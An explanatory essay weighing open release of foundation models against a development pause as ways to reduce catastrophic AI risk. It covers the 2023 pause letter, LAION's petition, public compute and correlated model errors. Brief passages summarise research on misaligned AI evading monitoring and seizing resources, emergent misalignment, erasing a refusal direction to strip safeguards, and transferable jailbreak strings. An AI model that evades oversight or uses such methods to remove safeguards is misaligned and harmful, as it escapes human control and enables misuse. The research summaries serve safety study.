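# Open access to foundation models or a development pause: which lowers catastrophic risk more?

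## The two strategies and the dangers they are meant to prevent

Open access and a development pause are both proposed as ways to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe, but they conflict. Supporters of open access want many parties to have the models, software and computing power to build their own AI systems, so that no single failure or owner determines the outcome. Supporters of a pause want developers to stop or slow work on the most capable systems until people know how to make them safe. Each camp tends to see the other's proposal as part of the problem. Once capable models circulate freely, a government that wants a pause has far more people to stop. A pause, in turn, needs an authority strong enough to enforce it, and many supporters of open access distrust that kind of power.

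"Catastrophe" needs a definition. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) uses "extreme risks" to mean risks of significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. AI models already cause harm on a smaller scale, through scams and biased output for instance, but the two camps disagree mostly about extreme risks.

### What there is to share

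A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others then adapt to many uses, such as conversation, programming or image analysis. It is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. The weights hold everything the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The main stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then fine-tune the model, which is a cheaper round of training that fits it to a purpose. They also use fine-tuning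 to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

When people talk about "opening" AI, they may mean that a developer shares its software and model designs, perhaps with the training data, or that it shares the trained weights. They may also mean sharing computing hardware, usually as time in a data centre. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) describes these components in more detail. It separates the model, made up of datasets, code and weights, from the chips, storage and low-level software needed to run it.

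These leave users with very different costs. Someone with the design and the code but no weights must still fund a training run. Someone with the weights skips that cost but needs chips to run the model, and usually more of them to alter it. Files cost almost nothing to copy, but a chip that one group is using is unavailable to another, so free downloads alone do not spread AI evenly. Basdevant and colleagues note that adapting a large model requires heavy investment in hardware, so well-resourced laboratories may keep their influence even where everything else is open.

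### From closed to fully open

A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes closed models that only the developer can use from those that outsiders can use through a website or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is of the second kind, and anyone can use it but nobody outside the company can download it.

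Structured access means that chosen or monitored users work with a model without receiving its weights. Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, is a current example. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with a beneficial purpose in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic vets these organisations and, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, keeps their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Structured access is not clearly separated from ordinary closed models, since Seger and colleagues use the term for any API through which a developer enforces limits on users, which would include Fable.

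An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The strongest in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Open-weight models come with licences, some of which set significant conditions. Under the licence for the earlier Kimi K3, for example, companies that sell the model as a hosted service need a separate agreement once they pass a threshold of $20 million (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). Such conditions can be hard to enforce. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it, and conclude that the technical availability of weights matters more for governance than the legal terms do.

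A fully open model comes with its weights, training code and training data, so that others can rebuild it as well as use it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle makes the best-known ones, including *Olmo 3*, a model family whose behaviour researchers can trace back to the training data. Such releases are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the full data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Most of what the press calls open-source AI is therefore open-weight AI. People can modify these models freely but cannot rebuild them from scratch with different choices, which matters for any argument about diversity.

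A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall them once others have copied them.

By December 2026, the best public models do work that recently took specialists a long time. Anthropic reports that its newest model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, putting it into a form a computer can check. The best open-weight models trail the best public closed ones by months.

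In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag between open-weight and public closed models by finding the day a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a combined set of benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, as no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. An overall score can hide wider gaps in particular fields, such as cybersecurity, and Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Even so, if the pattern holds, open-weight models that match today's public closed models will probably be available to download within a few months.

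### Open diversification and its chain of claims

The strategy of widening access so that many parties build different systems has no settled name. "Open diversification" is a convenient label. It depends on a chain of claims, each of which has to hold for the next to matter:

1. Wider access to models, software and hardware produces many builders.
2. Many builders produce systems that differ, because they choose different data, designs and purposes.
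3. Systems that differ do not all fail on the same input or for the same reason, and people can use one to check or resist another.

If all of this is right, the chance that one fault or one owner brings disaster goes down.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that open-weight models complement closed ones with defences that users can customise, and so reduce dependence on any single point of failure. One of the two organisations behind the document, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open-weight models and so has an interest in this conclusion. The document also gives a good reason for doubt. When a large share of applications are built on a few open base models, the models' unresolved flaws spread to all of those applications and can cause correlated, cascading failures. A fix reaches an application only if its downstream developer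 chooses to install it.

A monoculture is a condition in which many users and systems depend on the same or very similar models. Open access can produce one just as easily as closed access can. If a thousand companies fine-tune Kimi, there are a thousand builders, but their models are all versions of the same one. Weights are the cheapest thing to share, but also the most likely to lead to a monoculture. Sharing training code, data and hardware would do more to make models diverse, but would cost far more.

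Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, a statement by eighteen experts from companies, universities and civil society, that people who can download a model still need cloud infrastructure, technical training and language expertise to benefit from it. An open-access strategy that only releases weights therefore omits most of what would create new builders.

### A pause and its chain of claims

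"Pause" is a vague word until somebody makes four choices.

Proposals for a pause differ partly in what they would stop, which could be the training of new models, their release, certain lines of research, or the building of data centres. Halting only releases would let laboratories keep developing stronger systems for their own use, so it would not address the main concern of most supporters of a pause.

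Another is the threshold above which the halt applies. Regulators have tended to base thresholds on compute, the computing power used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act singles out models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a US executive order of 2023, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, used 10^26. Both thresholds were designed to trigger extra scrutiny, but a pause could use the same kind. An inspector can estimate compute before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. But training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from larger initial training runs. Developers can also train a smaller model on the outputs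 of a stronger one, a cheap method called distillation. A threshold based on training compute would miss much of the ability gained in these ways.

A pause can last for a fixed term or until some condition is met, such as agreement among scientists that a system is controllable. Companies can enforce it on themselves, a government can enforce it on the companies in its territory, or states can bind one another by treaty. Enforcement gets harder as training needs fewer large, visible sites, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes advances that let developers spread a training run over many locations.

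The case for a pause depends on three claims. The first is that delay gives people time. The second is that they use it for safety research and for building institutions, such as inspectorates, that can cope with dangerous systems. The third is that when development restarts, the danger is lower than it would have been without the delay. The second claim is uncertain because laboratories have commercial reasons to spend the pause preparing for the restart. The third could fail because of a hardware overhang. If chip factories keep working during the pause, the stock of computing power grows, and the first training runs afterwards could be far larger than any before.

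### Four routes to catastrophe

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with AI. Seger and colleagues worry most about models that help people build biological or chemical weapons or mount cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A pause appears to address this danger, but only for models above the threshold that have not yet been built. Open diversification appears to make it worse, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. Its supporters answer that defenders get the same tools. That argument has a good record for ordinary software, but Seger and colleagues doubt that it carries over to highly capable models, because their flaws take a long time to study and are hard to repair, and attackers have no reason to install the repaired versions. Developers have tried to measure a release's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what attackers could already do.

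Loss of control occurs when an AI system pursues ends that its makers did not intend and people cannot stop it. The system might, for example, evade monitoring or obtain money and computing power without permission. This is the danger that a pause addresses most directly. Open diversification protects against it only indirectly, by giving people many other systems to turn against a runaway one. Researchers disagree about whether open release makes loss of control more likely. Bateman and colleagues list autonomous behaviour that neither creators nor users intended among the possible harms of releasing weights. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release is worse than closed release in this respect. This lack of evidence should not carry much weight either way, since nobody has yet observed loss of control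 at catastrophic scale.

The third danger is concentration of power, in which one firm, state or group gains lasting dominance through AI. Open diversification has its most natural appeal as a response to this danger. Lambert, who builds open models, says one of the main reasons people want them is doubt that any single group can be trusted to govern the technology. A pause does little about concentration on its face and could make it worse, because it would keep the leading companies in their current order and give considerable power to the body that enforces it. A supporter of a pause can reply that it would prevent anyone from gaining a runaway lead.

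Correlated failure happens when different systems fail on the same inputs or for the same reason, so backups fail along with the systems they back up. Open diversification addresses this by design, if the systems really differ. A pause addresses it only by giving engineers time to find shared flaws in models already in use.

The two strategies are mostly meant to prevent different dangers. Two people can agree on every fact about open models and still disagree about what to do with them, because one thinks the most likely disaster is one company seizing power and the other fears an engineered pandemic. Some policies fall between the two strategies. Seger and colleagues want developers to hold back the weights of some highly capable models at first and perhaps release them later, once society is better prepared, which would delay access but not development. A government could also leave everything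 below a threshold open and halt work above it.

### Lowering a danger or postponing it

A strategy can make a catastrophe less likely or only delay it. Suppose, for illustration, that unrestricted development carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. Over ten years the total chance is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. If a three-year pause removes all the danger while it lasts and changes nothing afterwards, only seven of the ten years are dangerous, and the total falls to about 13 per cent. After three more years the total reaches 18 per cent again, so the pause has only delayed the danger.

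If people use the three-year pause well and the yearly chance of catastrophe after the restart is 1 per cent, the total over ten years is about 7 per cent, and the benefit keeps growing. If a hardware overhang pushes the yearly chance to 3 per cent, the total is about 19 per cent, slightly worse than with no pause. The total depends much more on the yearly chance after the restart than on the length of the pause. Delay is still worth something in itself to the people alive during it, but that benefit is separate from safety.

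The same question applies to open access, with the timing reversed. Releasing weights might weaken a dominant company this year but add to the danger of misuse for many years, since the copies stay in circulation while others learn to get more out of them. Or the danger might be greatest in the early years, before defenders have adapted. A fair comparison therefore has to cover the same period for both strategies and set both against what would happen otherwise, which at the end of 2026 is a race among closed laboratories with open-weight developers a few months behind. The choice of period can affect the conclusion. CSET notes that some people who favour opening today's models oppose opening future ones, and that the further ahead anyone looks, the more they have to speculate about the risks and benefits of models that nobody has built.

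## The 2023 pause letter and LAION's call for a shared open computing centre

In March 2023 supporters of the two strategies clashed directly for the first time. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market. In a letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, called for a halt to training any stronger model. A week later LAION, a German association that publishes open datasets and models, answered with a petition for a huge public computing centre whose models anyone could use and study.

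### A six-month halt above GPT-4

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public, verifiable and observed by all the key developers. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

The institute wanted a pause mainly because it feared loss of control. It said laboratories were racing to build "digital minds" that no one, not even their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. It also worried about propaganda and mass unemployment, and objected to "unelected tech leaders" making decisions of this size. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to ensure that any system following them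 was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments would meanwhile set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research. Work at or below GPT-4's level could continue.

The institute said little about open access in this plan. It came closest when it called for watermarking that would help track leaked models, a few weeks after someone had leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA.

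Critics asked whether a pause would let other countries catch up. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for that, but admitted that building the new rules and institutions would take longer than six months. These answers conflict, because a pause too short for other countries to catch up is also too short for the work it is meant to allow. The institute hoped that even a brief halt would help create the political will to finish that work.

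The threshold was a problem too. The institute suggested measuring a model's power by its training compute. But Hahn pointed out in *Open-source AI*, an article for the German technology site heise, that OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's size, architecture and training details. Nobody outside the company could therefore have said exactly where the threshold was.

### LAION's plan for a "CERN" of open AI

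LAION was a small organisation with a large influence. Its datasets had gone into Stable Diffusion, the best-known open image generator of the time, and Hahn put its community at about 20,000 people. One of its founders, Christoph Schuhmann, taught computer science at a school in Hamburg. Another, Jenia Jitsev, led a research group at the supercomputing centre in Jülich, which ran one of the largest machines in Europe, JUWELS. It had about 4,000 AI chips. Jitsev told Hahn that even machines of that kind were too small beside what the industrial laboratories had. (A researcher in that position would also gain from a bigger public machine.)

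*Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen et al., 2023) warned that universities, government agencies and whole nations were coming to rely on a few large corporations that operated with little transparency. It asked the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and any other willing country to jointly fund a research facility modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory. The facility would have at least 100,000 accelerators (chips for training AI models), or 25 times as many as the JUWELS supercomputer. Specialists in machine learning and supercomputing would run it under the oversight of democratically elected institutions.

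The facility's models would be open, and researchers would also see the training data. Schuhmann and colleagues argued that people with only API access to a model cannot find out what it has learned or how it works. Small companies and public bodies could fine-tune the models and keep control of the weights and data.

LAION's own work soon tested the argument for open data. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, the association's collection of about five billion captioned image links, and confirmed that more than a thousand of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version the following year. Thiel could make this check because the dataset was public, and no outsider could have done the same for a closed company's data. But openness also meant that developers had already trained models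 on the original and users had downloaded those models, so nobody could fully undo the problem.

The last part of the plan called for safety laboratories at the facility, with graded security levels like those in biology. Biology's levels run from 1 for harmless microbes to 4 for the deadliest, and each adds barriers between the sample and the outside world. Leading experts would carry out high-risk work in the laboratories under rules set by democratic institutions. They would study developments that most scientists expected to do serious harm and design countermeasures in time.

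The proposed safety laboratories, with security levels like those in biology, were LAION's main answer to catastrophic risk, but they are the least developed part of the petition. A level-4 biology laboratory protects people by keeping microbes inside. Schuhmann and colleagues wanted the safety research results to be available to society at large, and they did not explain what would happen to a model found too dangerous to publish. If the staff could withhold its weights, the centre would be offering structured access to its strongest models, as some companies do; otherwise, the security levels would protect nobody once the model was released.

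### The argument against slowing down

Schuhmann and colleagues called a slowdown "understandable but untenable". They argued that corporations and states would keep making advances "in the dark", while public researchers would lose the ability to examine advanced systems for safety. The version that LAION put up for signature, openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), mentioned "potentially malicious" actors among those who might carry on, but was more cautious about whether anyone would.

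Secrecy is a serious objection to a voluntary pause, but a weaker one to a pause with inspections. In 2023 very few organisations could train a model more powerful than GPT-4, and doing so required large data centres, which are hard to hide. The institute had asked for a verifiable pause, but apart from tracking computing power it said little about how to verify one, least of all in a state that did not want to take part. Secrecy was also common without a pause, as OpenAI's silence about GPT-4 showed.

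The point about public researchers doesn't fit what the institute had proposed. Public researchers had no models more powerful than GPT-4 to give up. Under the letter's terms they could have continued to study every existing system, and the institute wanted AI research to focus on making those systems more interpretable and robust. LAION could also have begun its project during the pause. According to Hahn, it wanted to build an open replica of GPT-4 as fast as possible, which the letter would have allowed because the replica would be no more powerful than the original. The two proposals would have come into conflict once the public centre wanted to train a more powerful model.

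The chief executive of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, signed the pause letter, while its head of strategy supported LAION.

The two sides disagreed more deeply about which disaster to fear. Hahn quoted the philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald, who thought it pointless to worry about losing control to algorithms because they have no instinct for power, while "their makers" have plenty. People who fear losing control will find this beside the point, because a system without an instinct for power can still do damage while pursuing a badly specified goal.

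### Independence, transparency and little about diversity

In its petition, LAION argues for open access, but hardly for open diversification. The petition's themes are independence from corporations, transparency and public scrutiny. The word "diverse" appears once, describing the machines in the computing centre. Schuhmann and colleagues never argued that many different AI systems would fail in different ways or keep one another in check.

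Schuhmann told heise that it would be risky for humanity if the world's population depended on opaque products from a few monopolists, delivered through a single API. Hahn's article adds that a provider can change a model's behaviour at will without telling its customers. Downloadable weights help with this single point of failure because a company can't alter the copy on someone else's computer, but they don't prevent a monoculture.

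With 100,000 accelerators, the managers of LAION's proposed centre could have trained one enormous model, which would have been the natural way to match GPT-4. They could also have split the machine into 25 parts the size of JUWELS and given each to a different team with its own data and ideas, which would have produced more diverse but weaker models. The petition does not specify how the centre would divide its computing time, although this matters more for diversity than whether the results are open.

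Commentators at the time read the proposal mainly as a plan to build public AI capacity. Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) welcomed it because governments would build AI themselves as well as regulate companies' AI. Open Future, which campaigns for public digital infrastructure, also thought that oversight by elected institutions answered the fear that open models were irresponsible. That answer holds for decisions about what to train, but elected institutions would have far less say over what people did with the weights once they were released.

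### Three ways openness might prevent a catastrophe

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) made a fuller argument about catastrophic risk in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, where they considered how open release would affect the chance of human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe. The 25 researchers, many of them at Oxford, called the subject highly speculative and noted that not all of them agreed with every view in the paper.

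They looked at a future in which developers create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that performs well across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the worst case AGI arrives before "technical alignment", their term for making a system behave as its creators and providers intend. Eiras and colleagues concede that the distinction between open and closed would then start to break down, because they doubt that anyone could contain an AGI that nobody could control. So openness offers no protection once the event that most worries supporters of a pause has happened. Its value depends on making that event less likely beforehand, and they suggest three mechanisms. (They also argue that if alignment succeeds, open models would help to maintain the balance of power.)

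One way open models could lower risk is by letting far more scientists work on alignment. This has clearly happened, at least in the study of how models work inside, which requires access to the weights. One example is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues. A model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, and a "direction" is a pattern across such a list. The team compared these lists as 13 open chat models read harmful and harmless requests, and in each model found one direction that largely controlled whether it refused. Erasing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

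Researchers learned from the result how shallow safety training can be. It also gave everyone an easy way to remove an open model's safeguards without further training. If more people work on alignment, more will publish methods like this one, and those methods can do more harm as the models in circulation become more capable.

Eiras and colleagues also expected an open ecosystem to give early warning of alignment failures, and perhaps to delay the creation of unaligned AGI. The best-known warning of recent years only partly supports this. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, a closed model that the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service, but it also appeared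 in an open-weight model. Later that year, Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced it in open models with as few as half a billion weights, small enough for a student to run, which made its causes much easier to study.

So the discovery itself did not require open weights, though much of the follow-up did. If open models trail the closed frontier by about three months, a failure that appears only at the highest level of ability will appear first inside a company. Open models are therefore a source of early warning only for failures that already occur in weaker systems. These warnings have led to much research, but it is hard to point to a developer that stopped training because of one.

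The remaining mechanism is that outsiders could use open models to monitor closed ones, whose owners might misuse them or fail to notice that they are misaligned. Eiras and colleagues cite a result that partly supports this. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used open models to compute strings of odd-looking text that made the models obey harmful requests. When tried on closed models, the same strings often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but hardly ever on Anthropic's Claude 2. The team had found a weakness that the companies needed to know about, without access to the companies' weights.

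Outsiders can learn from this what they can make a closed product do, but not what a company or government does with a model it never offers to the public, where misuse by the owner would be hardest to see. Open models are of little use for detecting such misuse without inspectors or informants inside the organisation. The evidence that openness helps with monitoring is therefore the weakest, while the evidence that it has widened safety research is good.

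Eiras and colleagues concluded that the benefits of openness outweighed the risks, but one of their reasons no longer holds. In 2024 they saw no evidence that AI could discover new software flaws of the kind attackers pay for. By 2026 models were finding serious flaws in widely used software. Misuse is therefore a greater risk than the paper assumed, whatever one thinks of the three mechanisms.

### Neither proposal succeeded

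LAION collected 3,627 signatures over three months, but no government built the facility. openPetition, which hosted the petition, lists it as failed. It gives a submission date of 1 June 2023 but also says the petitioner submitted nothing, so it is unclear whether LAION ever handed the petition in.

The pause letter drew 31,810 signatures, almost nine times as many as LAION's call, but it also failed in its main aim. A year later, the Future of Life Institute headlined its newsletter *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* In *The Pause Letter*, an anniversary article for the institute, Aguirre (2024) acknowledged that companies had instead invested heavily in the infrastructure to train still larger systems.

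The Future of Life Institute claimed some influence for the letter. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists a stricter draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House among the events of the following six months. But these events also followed the release of GPT-4, which would have alarmed politicians anyway, so it is difficult to know how much credit the letter deserves. In 2025 the institute stopped asking for a pause of fixed length. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, with about 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

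Private companies unexpectedly gave LAION part of what it wanted. Their open-weight models passed GPT-4 some time ago and now trail the best closed models by months, although Hahn had reported that people at Anthropic expected the richest companies' lead might become unassailable from 2025 or 2026. But Mozilla's survey showed that the companies releasing open-weight models generally kept the full data recipe to themselves, so LAION got little of the transparency it had argued for. Elected institutions did not oversee any of the work either.

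### Public computing since 2023

Governments have greatly expanded public computing since the petition, more for competitiveness than for safety. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) counts 12 supercomputers in Europe and 19 "AI factories", public centres that give start-ups and other users computing time and technical help. The most powerful factory has 25,000 high-performance processors, according to Agence Europe.

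In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing time on machines owned by various agencies and companies. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) cites an estimate that NAIRR's 2024 capacity was equivalent to a few thousand H100s, the standard Nvidia chip of that period.

Private data centres grew far faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks them, finds that the record size for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the private sites.

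| Site | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| JUWELS, Germany (public) | 2023 | about 4,000 A100 chips |
| LAION's proposed centre (public, never built) | 2023 | at least 100,000 accelerators |
| JUPITER, Germany (public) | planned in 2024, now running | about 24,000 chips, each roughly equal to an H100 |
| Colossus 1, United States (private) | September 2024 | equal to 100,000 H100s |
| Colossus 2, United States (private) | 2026, projected | equal to 1.4 million H100s |
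| EU gigafactories (public and private) | about 2028, planned | at least 75,000 or 100,000 advanced chips each |

LAION had asked for a machine as large as the largest private site would be about a year and a half later. If governments had built it at once, it would have led the world for a while. By the end of 2026, it would have had less than a tenth of the capacity that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected for Colossus 2. Colossus 2 is itself no longer the largest site by electrical power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks first a centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts, compared with 946 for Colossus 2.

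The figure of 100,000 accelerators has now reappeared in European policy. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes up to seven sites, four with at least 75,000 accelerators and three with at least 100,000. Bidding for one group of sites closed on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) keeps bidding for the other group open until 4 February 2027 because some governments need longer to approve their budgets. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reported an offer of 10 billion euros in public funding, but the EU has firmly committed about 1 billion of that, according to Open Future.

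The European gigafactories differ from the centres LAION had in mind because industry will lead them and the public contribution is a promise to buy computing time. They will also start well behind the largest private site. If they open in the second half of 2028 and that site keeps doubling its capacity every seven months, it will by then equal about 11 million H100s. A gigafactory with 100,000 new chips would have about a tenth of that capacity, even if each chip were worth ten H100s.

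Matching the largest companies may be the wrong aim for public computing. Bas and Acelas argued in 2024 that Europe's public machines would not help anyone train frontier models, because the machines were too small and had to serve many users, and the leading European companies had other suppliers. They recommended reserving time on the machines for work that companies neglect, including research on trustworthy AI and independent evaluation of the strongest models. That would help bring more people into alignment research, which has the best evidence of the mechanisms Eiras and colleagues describe, without a publicly funded race to the frontier. A government could also fund this work during a pause.

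The Swiss model Apertus is the closest thing to the open models that LAION wanted. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, built it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. It came out in 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model* reports that the team publishes everything from the development process, including data preparation, and does not aim to compete with the budgets of the leading companies. CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 in July 2026 and plans regular updates.

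Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus has had more than four million downloads and some practical uses. Early users complained that it got basic questions wrong. Version 1.5 has narrowed the gap with rival models but is still weak on important tasks. Even so, Apertus is a more useful case for open diversification than another fine-tuned copy of a Chinese or American model, because its makers chose their own data and trained it from scratch. They could do this because they had a public supercomputer and other people's published methods.

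## Experiments on whether different AI models fail in different ways

Open diversification rests on the assumption that developers who work separately, as the Apertus team did, build systems that make different mistakes. Researchers can test this because some leaderboards publish every model's answer to every question. The results so far mostly weaken the case for the strategy. Models from different companies share far more mistakes than they would by chance, and the most accurate models tend to share the most.

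### A better tool that makes the group worse off

Theorists worried about shared algorithms before anyone had measured how alike modern AI models are. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have the applicants ranked by its own recruiters or by a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

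In a simplified version, one applicant in a large pool is outstanding and the rest are ordinary. A firm's recruiters rank this applicant first 60 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 80 per cent of the time. When either fails to do so, the applicant ends up too far down the list for anyone to notice.

If both firms rely on their own recruiters, the outstanding applicant gets a job unless both teams miss, so the chance is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84 per cent. Each firm has a 42 per cent chance of hiring the applicant. If one firm switches to the algorithm, its chance rises to 56 per cent and its rival's falls to 36. The rival then switches too, which raises its chance to 40. But both firms now use the same list, so they miss the same applicants. The outstanding applicant gets a job only 80 per cent of the time, and each firm's chance is 40 per cent, down from 42 at the start. The best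 result for the group would be one firm using each method, which gives the applicant a 92 per cent chance of a job, but each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a trap like this exists for recruiters of any skill if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who comes first, the top candidate in either ranking must be better, on average, than that ranking's second candidate. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of ranking error meet both conditions, but in at least one other model, sharing the algorithm does no harm.

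People usually borrow the worry about monoculture from farming, where one blight can destroy a whole crop. In the hiring model, the loss occurs without any such unusual event. It was about 4 per cent in one case that Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out and far less in another. They also found cases where the firms would gain from the best possible hiring but end up with an overall loss when they share the algorithm. If the algorithm is good enough, sharing it is an improvement. In the example above, an algorithm that succeeded 90 per cent of the time would leave both firms better off.

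Later theoretical papers mostly make the problem look milder. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically when firms plan around the shared ranking instead of following it. The objection most relevant to AI comes from *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which argues that everyone could share one tool that averages the judgements of many algorithms, and that with enough algorithms it would almost always pick the best candidates. This works if the algorithms make independent errors, so that the errors cancel out. Only measurement can settle whether real models make independent errors.

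### How often two wrong models agree

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement. It used results from two leaderboards that tested models on versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, provided results for 349 open models on 12,032 questions, most with ten possible answers. Stanford's Helm leaderboard provided results for 71 models, open and closed, on 14,042 questions with four possible answers.

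For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, the models matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm matched more often than they would have by chance.

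These figures, including the 60 per cent, overstate the share of failures that have a common cause. Exam writers choose tempting wrong answers, so even two students who had never met would make the same mistakes more often than chance. Some answer keys are also wrong, which makes every good model appear to err in the same way. Bad keys would inflate the result most for the strongest models, because these make few real errors. But someone who trusts whatever two models agree on is misled just as much by a tempting wrong answer as by a shared bug.

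Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all firms use one model, 75 per cent of applicants get no interview, however many firms there are. If 20 firms judged independently, 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each of the 20 firms used a model chosen at random, about 20 per cent got no interview.

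Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the 20 per cent is failure. But the result gives a fair picture of how much diversity among current models helps. Using several models is much better than using one, though their failures are far from independent.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

More accurate models agree more often even when they have nothing to do with each other, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent. They will therefore match on 82 per cent by luck alone. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on a measure that subtracts this luck:

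similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and a higher score means they share more mistakes. Goel and colleagues refined the score by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to every option, as well as its final choice.

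They sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests, and in all 14 subjects of the larger one. Models were only slightly more similar on hard questions than on easy ones, so the trend is not fully explained by strong models failing the same hard questions.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with their own measure. On Helm, when both models in a pair were one standard deviation above average in accuracy, they gave the same wrong answer on about 14 percentage points more of the questions they both got wrong. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. A cautious user who buys the two best models from two different companies may therefore get less protection than they expect.

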